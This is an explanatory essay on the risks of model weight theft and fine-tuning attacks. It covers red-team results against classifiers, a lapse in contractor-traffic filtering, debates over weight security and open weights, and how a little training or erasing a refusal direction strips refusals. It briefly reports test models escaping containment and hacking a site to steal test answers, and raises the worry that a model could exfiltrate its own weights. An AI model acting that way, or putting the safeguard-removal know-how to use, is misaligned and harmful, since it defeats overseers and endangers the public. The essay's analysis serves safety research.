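# Model weight theft and fine-tuning attacks: the risks that remain when a hosted AI model refuses well

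## What keeps a hosted model from answering a harmful request

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI offer their strongest AI models as hosted services. Customers send requests and receive answers over the internet, while the model stays on computers the company controls. These models almost always refuse to help with a biological weapon. Model weight theft and fine-tuning attacks are two ways to get past that refusal without relying on clever wording. A thief copies the model and runs it elsewhere, while a fine-tuning attacker trains it a little further so that it stops refusing. Researchers disagree about how much either attack matters, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what produces a refusal.

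### Weights and the API

A large language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Training software feeds the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. All of the model's abilities, from translating a letter to finding a flaw in a web browser, depend on those numbers. The software for running a model is ordinary and easy to get, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model themselves.

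Customers of a hosted model never have a copy of it. They send requests to the company's computers and receive answers through an interface called an API. Each request is tied to an account, and the company's systems check what that account may use. The company may add standing instructions (a "system prompt") before the text reaches the model, which then generates an answer piece by piece. Other programs can read the request and the answer during this process and stop the exchange. The company may keep a record for a while so that staff or other programs can look for patterns later.

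### Inside the weights and outside them

Refusal training builds protection into the model's weights. After the first long round of training, developers train the model again on examples of how an assistant should behave, including when it should decline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes this stage as fitting the model's behavior to a written statement of values, called a constitution. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, but it can be separated from the model's abilities. For testing, Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which retain those abilities but lack the harmlessness safeguards.

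The other safeguards run outside the model. A classifier is a separate program that checks requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic began running strong classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company made them. Staff sorted uses of the model into prohibited, permissible but sensitive, and clearly fine. They generated artificial examples of each, then trained language models to tell them apart. Slower programs, called offline monitors, review stored traffic afterwards. They can be more thorough because nobody is waiting for an answer, but they can't stop an exchange while it is happening.

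Providers also check accounts to decide which safeguards apply to each one. Anthropic exempts some vetted organizations from particular classifiers, since a vaccine laboratory may need answers that a stranger should not get. Providers can also ban an account outright. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025.

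| Protection | Where it sits | If someone else runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Still present, until further training removes it |
| Classifiers | Separate programs on the company's computers | Gone |
| Account checks | The company's sign-up and access systems | Gone |
| Monitoring | The company's records of traffic | Gone |
| Bans | The company's control of accounts | Gone |

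Some protections depend on both the model's weights and the company hosting it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a model trained to refuse more broadly when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. The weights contain this training, but OpenAI supplies the flag, and someone running a copy would have no reason to supply it.

### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, which makes the division between a model and its safeguards unusually easy to see. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defenders of critical software. The two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers around it for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of rival frontier models, and distillation, which means training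 another model on Fable's answers. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the Glasswing partners.

Cybersecurity checks happen in two stages. A small program called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The probe sends suspicious conversations to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether to block the request. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user gets a notice. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason attached, unless they have opted into the same fallback. In its launch post, Anthropic estimated that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and conceded that some of those requests are harmless. It later retrained the biology classifier to trigger on fewer benign questions,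 which doesn't involve changing the model's weights.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its classifiers keep passing the work to that model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks inside a simplified copy of part of the browser. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Someone who copied the weights would have Mythos 5, without any classifiers Anthropic still runs around it. The company kept this arrangement for the next versions, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

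### How strong the refusals are

In the June card's simplest refusal test, Anthropic sent the models harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, without trying to trick them, and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. Mythos 5 scored 97.09% with no outside safeguards running. Fable 5 scored 96.94% through the API with its classifiers on, a difference within the margin of error. The classifiers presumably had little effect because they cover only a few subjects, while the test covers many. For ordinary harmful requests, nearly all the protection comes from refusal training.

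Anthropic set up a separate exercise around cyberattacks to test its safeguards against determined attackers. It wrote tasks that somewhat weaker models could usually complete, so that the safeguards, not a lack of skill, would be the likely cause of a failure. Testers then looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts (or programs that generate and manage prompts) that get a model to answer what it should refuse. Anthropic worries more about a universal jailbreak, which works on most or all of the tasks, than about one that works on a single task, because an attacker can reuse it. The company expected the classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not expect them to be perfect.

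Its own automated attacker, built from a helpful-only model, had up to 400 turns per attempt and could back up and try again whenever it was blocked. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards. In a public contest with cash rewards, participants made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of effort. They found no universal jailbreak and two task-specific ones, both on simpler tasks.

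The contest figure is weaker evidence than it looks because participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They also had no API access, which ruled out heavy automation, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists these caveats. A private contest on Fable 5 brought 2,000 submissions and no successes, but it was short and admitted only people Anthropic had verified.

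The results from outside specialists are more mixed. One partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful cyber requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not rely on public techniques, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses tools, and the model sometimes completed several malicious steps. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack in that time, and they were still working on this when Fable 5 launched. The institute warned against treating these times as a measure of the safeguards' strength, since its staff had little time to adapt their methods to a new setting. A private firm, Trajectory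 Labs, found no universal jailbreak either, but it got Opus 4.8 behind Fable-like safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw, using a strategy that took five days to adapt to the launch version.

Anthropic describes all this as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That seems fair for long, multi-step attacks, but it probably overstates the difficulty of getting single questions answered, given how quickly the institute got its first answers.

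### When the outside protections were off

A classifier only protects the traffic that passes through it. AI companies hire contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with models and rate their answers, and use the ratings in training. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, that its blocking biological classifiers did not run on any of its human-feedback traffic from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with such classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this traffic involved roughly 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that would have stopped someone with bad intentions. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

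The gap occurred because the traffic carried a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so no reviewer received a warning. The lack of logging probably explains much of why the gap lasted eleven months.

Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message the contractors and staff had sent in the period. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate testing of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts picked at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations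 were short and building a weapon would take sustained help.

That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on Sonnet 5's first pass, since people read 92 transcripts and never saw anything the model missed. Anthropic wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" in its own systems, and it retroactively raised its February 2026 assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), argues that a gap this long in a control that also stopped its own logging is serious whatever the outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes that if someone reported having beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had bypassed them without a jailbreak.

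The months of red-teaming tested how well the classifiers resist attack when they are running. The contractor gap concerned whether they are running at all, which depends on how a company has configured each of its many streams of traffic. A wrong setting can undo the protection without anyone attacking it.

### Jailbreaks, theft and fine-tuning

A jailbreak changes only the prompt. The company still holds the unchanged weights, and its classifiers, records and account controls remain in place. It can therefore find the jailbreak in stored traffic, retrain a classifier against it within days or weeks, and ban the people using it. Anthropic requires all traffic on its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that only become visible across many requests.

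The host can also switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer. A blog summary, *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), reports Anthropic's position that the concern came from one narrow jailbreak, which had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later and Fable 5 returned worldwide. Anthropic could disable the models because it held the weights.

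If someone steals a model's weights by copying them out of the company's systems, which is called exfiltration, the only protection left is the model's refusal training, and the thief can train that away. The company can't ban the thief, patch the copy or shut it down. The same is true when someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to anyone, except that the company chose to release it. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a highly capable state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, and gave weight theft as its example. It added that it did not believe such states were making this a priority.

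The other route needs no break-in, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer supplies examples, the company trains its model further on them, and the customer uses the altered model through the API. The weights never leave the company, and it can still run its classifiers, check accounts and keep records. But the customer can influence the model's trained habit of refusing, which a jailbreak leaves unchanged.

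## Three views of the risk that remains

Classifiers, account checks and bans no longer apply once a model's weights leave the company. People who study the problem agree on this but disagree about what to do. Some conclude that a model's refusals are only as reliable as the company's control of the weights, so further effort should go into guarding the weights. Others think a thief would gain little that isn't already free to download, or that no company can keep out a determined state at a price worth paying. Still others would change the weights so that whoever obtains them can't do much harm. One person can hold parts of all three views. Anthropic, for example, has argued for guarding weights, admits that it could not stop the most capable thieves, and has worked on ways to make weights less dangerous if stolen.

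### Refusals are only as good as control of the weights

The fullest case for guarding weights comes from RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security. In its report, RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of everything the developer has spent on data, algorithms and computing. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the report, explained the reasoning in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

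Nevo argues that a thief avoids the cost of training a model and pays only to run it. Estimates at the time put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, before counting staff and infrastructure. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would still need some skill, and perhaps details of the model's design that the weights don't fully reveal, but Nevo considers these minor compared with the cost of producing the weights.

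Theft also removes the company's other defenses. Once the thief has escaped the monitoring and trained away the refusals, Nevo says, "there's almost nothing to stop" them from abusing the model.

The thief can also use the model unobserved. Jailbreaking a hosted model leaves a trail in the company's records, but running a stolen copy on other machines doesn't, and the company may not even know that the copy exists. Nevo gives the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, as an example of how long a skilled intruder can stay hidden. A group that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to sponsor put a backdoor into a routine software update. About 18,000 organizations installed it, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them to explore. They had roughly 14 months of access before anyone caught them, and outsiders still don't know everything they took. A developer that lost its weights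 this way could spend a year improving its classifiers while the thief ran a copy without any classifiers.

The company also cannot take back a stolen copy. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter from companies including Microsoft, supports open-weight models but concedes that developers cannot control weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same point in a post for Anthropic (2026). This also applies to stolen weights, although a state that steals a model may keep it to itself, whereas a published model is available to everyone at once.

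Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would soon lose its value as newer ones overtook it. Nevo said it depends on what the defender fears. In economic competition between countries, an aging model loses value, although the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Nevo worries more about someone using a model "to do something terrible", and a model that can help with that today will still be able to help after its maker releases a better one.

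*Closing the AI Security Gap* extends the argument to models that outsiders never see. Besides helpful-only versions, companies keep models that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the behavior, and versions fine-tuned to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities. Some of these have no refusals for a thief to remove. The essay proposes "differential security", meaning that any internal model more dangerous than the company's best public one should get stronger protection by default. The author also worries that such a model could copy its own weights out of the company's systems. Companies' safety policies already tie security to the risk a model poses, but the author finds them vague about what extra protection an internal model would get.

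Two former White House officials have publicly criticized security at OpenAI and Anthropic. Brianna Rosen, who served on the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). RAND's scale runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, through SL3, which should stop criminal gangs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND thanks for contributing ideas to its report, told the newspaper that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Neuberger thinks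 the companies' spending on security doesn't match how gravely they talk about risk. Anthropic objects that RAND assessed it without access to its internal systems.

### Why better refusals make the weights matter more

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any year there is a 10% chance that someone causes serious harm by misusing a hosted model through its API, and a 2% chance that someone does so with a copy of the weights. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2%, so the chance of at least one is 11.8%. The table shows how that 11.8% changes when the company improves either the model's refusals or the security of its weights.

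| Yearly misuse risk through the API | Yearly misuse risk through the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 2.05% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |

Cutting the API risk from 10% to 0.5% removes most of the danger. Another tenfold cut could easily take as much work again, but it would lower the total risk by less than half a percentage point. The total can't fall below the 2% weights risk, however well the hosted model refuses. Once the API risk is down to 0.5%, halving the weights risk lowers the total by a full percentage point.

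API safeguards still matter. They matter far more than protecting the weights at the start of the example, and a company with weak refusals should fix those first. The example is also simplified, because it counts every harm as equally bad and the two risks as unrelated. In practice, the same group might try both routes, and a state with a stolen model could do more damage than a lone user with a jailbreak. Nobody knows the real percentages. Even so, when refusals are good, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the weights.

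Anthropic argues in its August 2026 Risk Report, summarized by ai.rud.is, that tighter safeguards may also raise the risk of weight theft. Stricter customer checks, limits on using the model without leaving records, and defenses against distillation all make the model's abilities harder to access through the API, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Anthropic also says the risk is growing because companies keep adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because models are improving faster than defenses.

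This shift would matter more once the API risk is already low. Suppose again that the API risk falls from 10% to 0.5%. The weights risk would have to rise from 2% to more than 11% to cancel that gain, which is hard to imagine. But if the API risk then fell another tenfold, to 0.05%, a rise in the weights risk from 2% to about 2.4% would cancel the whole benefit. A company whose model already refuses well could therefore spend heavily on better refusals and end up no safer.

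It is unclear how far attackers would shift from jailbreaking to stealing weights. Most people who give up on a jailbreak have no means of breaking into a data center, so blocking them would not lead them to theft. The argument applies mainly to states and well-funded groups, and many of those would want the weights anyway. It seems right about the direction of the shift, but it probably matters less for lone attackers than its wording suggests.

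### A thief could download something nearly as good

The 2% in the example is the chance that somebody steals the weights in a given year, multiplied by the chance that the theft leads to harm that would not have happened otherwise. A 10% chance of theft and a 20% chance of added harm would produce it. Guarding the weights lowers the chance of theft. Many skeptics reply that the chance of added harm is already small, because an attacker who couldn't steal Anthropic's model would download someone else's.

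This argument depends on how we measure uplift, the extra harm someone can do with a model. Safety tests often compare people who have a model with people who have none. For theft, it is fairer to compare the stolen model with the best one that anyone can download. If the downloadable model is almost as capable, and users can fine-tune away its refusals too, a thief gains very little for taking a great risk.

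*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how the gap between closed and open-weight models has widened and narrowed. In early 2025 OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models, OpenAI's closed and DeepSeek's open-weight. Within months OpenAI and Anthropic had released much better closed models, and soon afterwards an update brought DeepSeek's model close to them again. The UK AI Security Institute has since estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Lawfare. In some subjects there may be almost no lag. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* cites security researchers who found that a model from China's Zhipu AI could match the latest American models at finding security bugs, though it trailed them on other tasks. A post on ai.rud.is goes further and says it is odd to keep Mythos 5 for invited partners while equally capable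 models such as Zhipu's GLM 5.3 "roam free".

On this account, a theft only brings forward by a few months what would have happened anyway. Nevo's point that a dangerous model stays dangerous doesn't quite refute this view, because the skeptics can agree that a stolen model will be just as dangerous in a year and add that anyone will be able to download its equal by then. A state could also use distillation, which Amodei believes can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. A government willing to do that would gain only those months by stealing the weights.

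A few months can still matter a great deal. Project Glasswing gives defenders early access to Mythos 5 so they can repair critical software before attackers have a comparable model, and theft would remove that head start. A model can also be slightly behind on average but far behind in one ability. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 built working attacks about ten times as often as the older Opus 4.8. A thief who wanted that ability would not settle for a model that was only slightly behind on average.

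The skeptics' argument is weakest for the abilities that worry people most, because it also depends on other companies continuing to publish their best weights. If a developer found that its next model could help someone make a pandemic virus, it might keep the weights private, or its government might require it to. The closed model would then have no free equivalent, so its theft would add a great deal of risk.

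### The case for open weights

The July 2026 letter gives a different reason to doubt that keeping models closed makes anyone safer. Microsoft organized it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI, which was added late. Microsoft closed the list at more than 270 signatories, and Anthropic was not among them.

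According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models when the letter came out, and many American companies, including several signatories, use those models. Much of the letter is about competition, lower costs and freedom from a single supplier. Its argument about safety has three steps.

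The signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that if only a few companies hold advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure. They expect attackers to use advanced AI in any case, so they say defenders need models of comparable strength to find and fix weaknesses first. They also argue that more people can study an open model, which makes it more likely that someone will notice its flaws and build better safeguards. They compare this with open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and which now runs most of the internet.

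The argument is stronger than it may look when applied to theft, because secrecy makes a theft less likely but a successful one more damaging. Suppose three companies hold an ability nobody else has, and a hostile state steals it from one of them. The state now has an advantage over every hospital, bank and power company that never had access. If those defenders had already been using a similar model, the theft would have given the state much less of an advantage.

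That same month, models that OpenAI was testing with their guardrails removed broke out of the isolated system meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that "secrecy is not the answer" and that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. teiss reports his remark in an article about a Chinese model's part in stopping the attack, and adds that guardrails can hinder defenders because their work looks so much like an attacker's.

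Amodei agrees with much of the letter, and says Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. Producing and distributing a defense takes years even when everything goes well, as it did with the American COVID-19 vaccine program. He wants mandatory safety tests to settle the question for each model, open or closed, before release. The Center for AI Safety also thinks attackers generally have the advantage.

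Both answers could be right, but in different fields. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so giving many defenders strong models could plausibly leave software safer overall. No one can fix the human body's weaknesses that quickly, so the letter's comparison with open-source software fits cybersecurity much better than biology.

The letter is also compatible with guarding closed weights. Its signatories call unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models a legitimate concern, and OpenAI signed it while keeping its strongest models closed. A company can consistently publish its weaker models and keep its best one closed. The letter does undercut the broader assumption that a model is safe because its owner hasn't released it.

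### Keeping states out may cost too much

Some people accept that weight theft would do serious harm but still oppose a large effort to prevent it, because they expect the effort to fail or to take more resources than it is worth. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, calls them "security doomers" and considers them reasonable. His *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* gives the most careful statement of their position, then argues against it.

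They start from the attacker's advantages. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one way in, so a defender has to protect them all. States can also spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's heavily guarded uranium plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Even the US government lost millions of security-clearance applications to Chinese hackers. AI companies rely on an especially complicated and constantly changing mix of hardware, software and suppliers, and any employee could be a spy or be threatened by one.

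A doomer could use a calculation from Nevo. In it, 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds.

Strong security also slows research. Fewer people can work directly on a model, and researchers who can't discuss each other's projects miss each other's mistakes. In early 2025, Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A measure that halved a company's speed would wipe out such a lead, and staff who found the rules unbearable could join a nearby rival. Rosen, who wants much stronger security, accepts that the measures he calls for, which include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting staff access, could slow the development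 of new models.

Security clearances would be harder still. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and the government might never complete background checks on many of them. Those who passed would work under constant surveillance. Neuberger, who was the National Security Agency's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden's leaks, described a system there that treated every employee as a possible threat. An AI company run that way might protect its secrets but lose the researchers whose work made them valuable.

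This reasoning doesn't imply that theft is harmless. If a company can't prevent the theft of a dangerous model, it might decide not to build it, or focus on limiting the damage afterwards. Brundage mentions that some people have proposed another answer, a standoff between states similar to nuclear deterrence.

### Brundage's reply

Brundage thinks the doomers are right about AI companies' secrets in general but wrong about weights. A researcher can remember an algorithmic idea and pass it on in a sentence or two, so a company will struggle to keep it secret for long. Weights are easier to protect because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and a company can limit how fast data leaves its computers. At an illustrative rate of ten megabytes a second, two terabytes would take more than two days of uninterrupted transfer, which gives defenders time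 to notice.

Hardly anyone needs a copy of the weights. Customers and most researchers only need to send a model requests, or sometimes to fine-tune it, and they can do both while the weights stay where they are. Restricting access is therefore the best way to reduce the risk in Nevo's example, where 50 employees have access. If the company cut that number to five, the chance of a leak on the same assumptions would fall to about 10%. If it also required two people to approve any transfer, as Brundage proposes, a leak would require two disloyal employees among the five, and the chance would fall to about 0.4%. That calculation ignores outside hackers and people who recruit each other, but it shows how much a company can reduce the risk without finding more trustworthy staff.

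Brundage then points to secrets that people have kept while still using them. A small number of cryptographic keys underpin secure websites across the world, and their owners routinely keep them safe even though a thief could make billions from them. Governments have spent billions of dollars to keep nuclear weapons ready for use at any moment but hard to steal, and they have mostly succeeded. Brundage has a similarly modest goal for AI, which is to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent one.

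He also expects the price of security to fall. Companies and governments could share the cost of research instead of each solving the same problems alone. For example, they could work together on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, or publish designs for secure APIs that smaller developers could copy. Some security tools have even made work easier. Single sign-on, for example, lets employees use one login for many systems.

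Brundage also argues that weights are worth protecting. DeepSeek appeared to match an OpenAI model cheaply, but Brundage says the real cost was well above the few million dollars people quoted, and the result still trailed OpenAI's best. Distillation may copy only some of a model's abilities. Even if most weights turn out not to need this protection, some will, such as those of a model trained on very sensitive data, and a company that waits for such a model before developing the technology will be too late.

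The reply is convincing about where to concentrate effort, but less so about whether the effort will succeed. Brundage concedes that confidential computing did not yet work for models as large as the ones companies run, and he claims that weight security is possible largely because he has not seen an argument that it is impossible. Model weights are harder to protect than a cryptographic key, which can stay in one small device that does very little, because a popular model has to run on thousands of chips, in many buildings, under software that engineers change every day. In August 2026, more than a year after Brundage wrote, Anthropic still said that its security could not handle states that use previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

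### Make the weights safe to lose

If companies can't be sure they will prevent the theft of their weights, they could try to make the weights less useful to a thief. In the example above, this would lower the 20% chance that a theft adds harm but leave the 10% chance of theft unchanged. Cutting the 20% to 5% would reduce the weights risk from 2% to 0.5%, the same reduction as preventing three-quarters of the thefts.

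A thief may be able to remove ordinary refusal training with a little more training, so researchers have looked for more durable protections. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Another is to build tamper-resistant safeguards into the weights, designed to survive further training. A third is modular training, which aims to keep a dangerous subject in a separate part of the model that the developer can remove before anyone else gets a copy. In his reply to the open letter, Amodei mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

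This approach is attractive because a single protection would work whether a spy stole the weights, an employee leaked them or the developer published them on purpose. It would also help with fine-tuning services. The company would not need to notice a theft or leak, or know who was responsible. Of the three approaches, only this one offers any protection for open-weight models once they are released.

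Making protections durable also depends less on politics, because a developer can change its own training without anyone's permission. Guarding weights against states may require government help, new hardware and a willingness to move more slowly than competitors. If durable protections worked, companies could share more of their models, and the signatories of the open letter would get much of what they want without the misuse that Amodei fears.

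Even a safeguard that nobody could remove would leave a risk of theft, because vaccine laboratories and software defenders need some of the dangerous knowledge. If Anthropic removed that knowledge from the public model, the company would have to keep another version that still had it, and a capable thief would target that version.

A company that built perfect protection into every model it sold would still need to guard the few models it left unprotected, such as helpful-only models and deliberately dangerous research versions. That task would be smaller, because the company could keep these models on fewer machines, give fewer people access to them, and accept inconvenience that it could never impose on millions of users. This is close to Brundage's proposal to secure a few important models very well, and to the differential security that *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends. Built-in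 protection therefore seems more useful for reducing how much a company has to guard than for replacing guarding altogether.

### The questions that divide them

Stolen weights would be far less dangerous than Nevo supposes if removing a model's refusals took a lot of further training or ruined the model. Keeping the weights secure is not enough if a company sells fine-tuning and can't tell harmful customers from ordinary ones, because the harmful customers can use that service to remove the refusals in the same way.

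People who want protections inside the weights also have to show that those protections last when an attacker can keep training the model. If they don't, the focus returns to preventing theft, including how well companies now defend their weights and against which attackers. The skeptics' case depends on how much more a thief would gain than someone who downloads the best free model, which may differ between hacking and biology. The answers to these questions affect how much security is worth the burden it places on research, and whether companies or governments should set that level.

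## How further training removes refusals, and how little it takes

In nearly every model researchers have tested, a small amount of further training removed most refusals and left the model about as capable as before. This follows fairly directly from how models learn.

### What a training step changes

A model gets its knowledge from pre-training, the first long round of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a text. To predict a chemistry textbook well, for example, it has to learn some chemistry. At this stage, the model has not yet been trained to refuse. It will often continue a harmful question with an answer, because answers tend to follow questions in its training text.

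The model learns to refuse at a later stage of training, from a far smaller set of examples. This stage adds almost no knowledge of chemistry, but it changes which requests the model answers and which it refuses.

Both stages rely on the same rule, gradient descent, and so does any fine-tuning afterwards. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the examples at hand. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer, added up over all the examples. Software then calculates the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts every weight to bring the loss down:

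new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The software repeats this many times. Each step starts from the existing weights, but the loss covers only the new examples. Unless some of those examples call for a refusal, the loss doesn't rise when a step makes the model worse at refusing, so training doesn't correct the change. Researchers call the general problem catastrophic forgetting. A developer can preserve an old behavior by mixing examples of it into the new training data, but someone who wants to remove the behavior will leave them out.

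The same rule explains why knowledge mostly survives. Suppose a model is trained on an answer it would normally refuse to give. In this invented example, it gives the answer's first word a probability of only 2%, because it would normally start with an apology, but gives each later word 90%, because it learned the subject in earlier training. The loss on a word with probability p is −ln p, which is 3.9 for the first word and 0.1 for each later one. Training pushes up the model's score for the right word in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.98 for the first word and 0.10 for each later one. Training therefore pushes about ten times as hard on the first word, which determines whether the model answers, as on any later word, because the model's predictions of the content were already nearly right.

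*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a related theory from Ji and colleagues (2024), who compare a model to a spring. In their account, each set of training data pulls the model toward the behavior it taught, and larger sets pull harder. The pre-training data is far larger than the safety data, so later training of almost any kind lets the model spring back toward its pre-trained behavior. The theory correctly predicts the direction of this change, but not how much training it takes.

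### A few directions among thousands

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have looked for the part of the computation that produces a refusal. A model's activations at each layer are a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found in each a single direction in the activations that controls refusal. Erasing it led the models to answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model warned that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction barely changed the models' other abilities. Llama 3's 70-billion-weight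 model scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test without it, against 79.9% normally. However, scores on a test of truthfulness dropped by one to four points in the largest model of each family, possibly because that test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which models have also learned to treat with care.

If refusal depends on one direction among thousands, a small change can disable it without affecting the rest of the model. The researchers cautioned, however, that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and that the result might not hold for larger or proprietary models.

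Later work found many directions that control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 groups of requests that models decline, including requests for help with crimes and questions too vague to answer. The directions for different groups were often far apart, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the models refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. Erasing the direction for safety refusals removed most of those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

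So the "single direction" in the 2024 paper's title is too simple. But five dimensions out of several thousand is still very few, and the part of refusal that matters for safety still looks narrow enough that a model could lose it without losing much else.

Recognizing a harmful request also seems to be separate from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found different directions for the two, and that a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the signal for harm remained. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar after fine-tuning in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained six open-weight models on 100 harmful examples each, which cut refusals from above 90% to 6% or less. They then applied a simple classifier, fitted to the original model's activations, to the altered model. It ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one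 between 75% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and layer.

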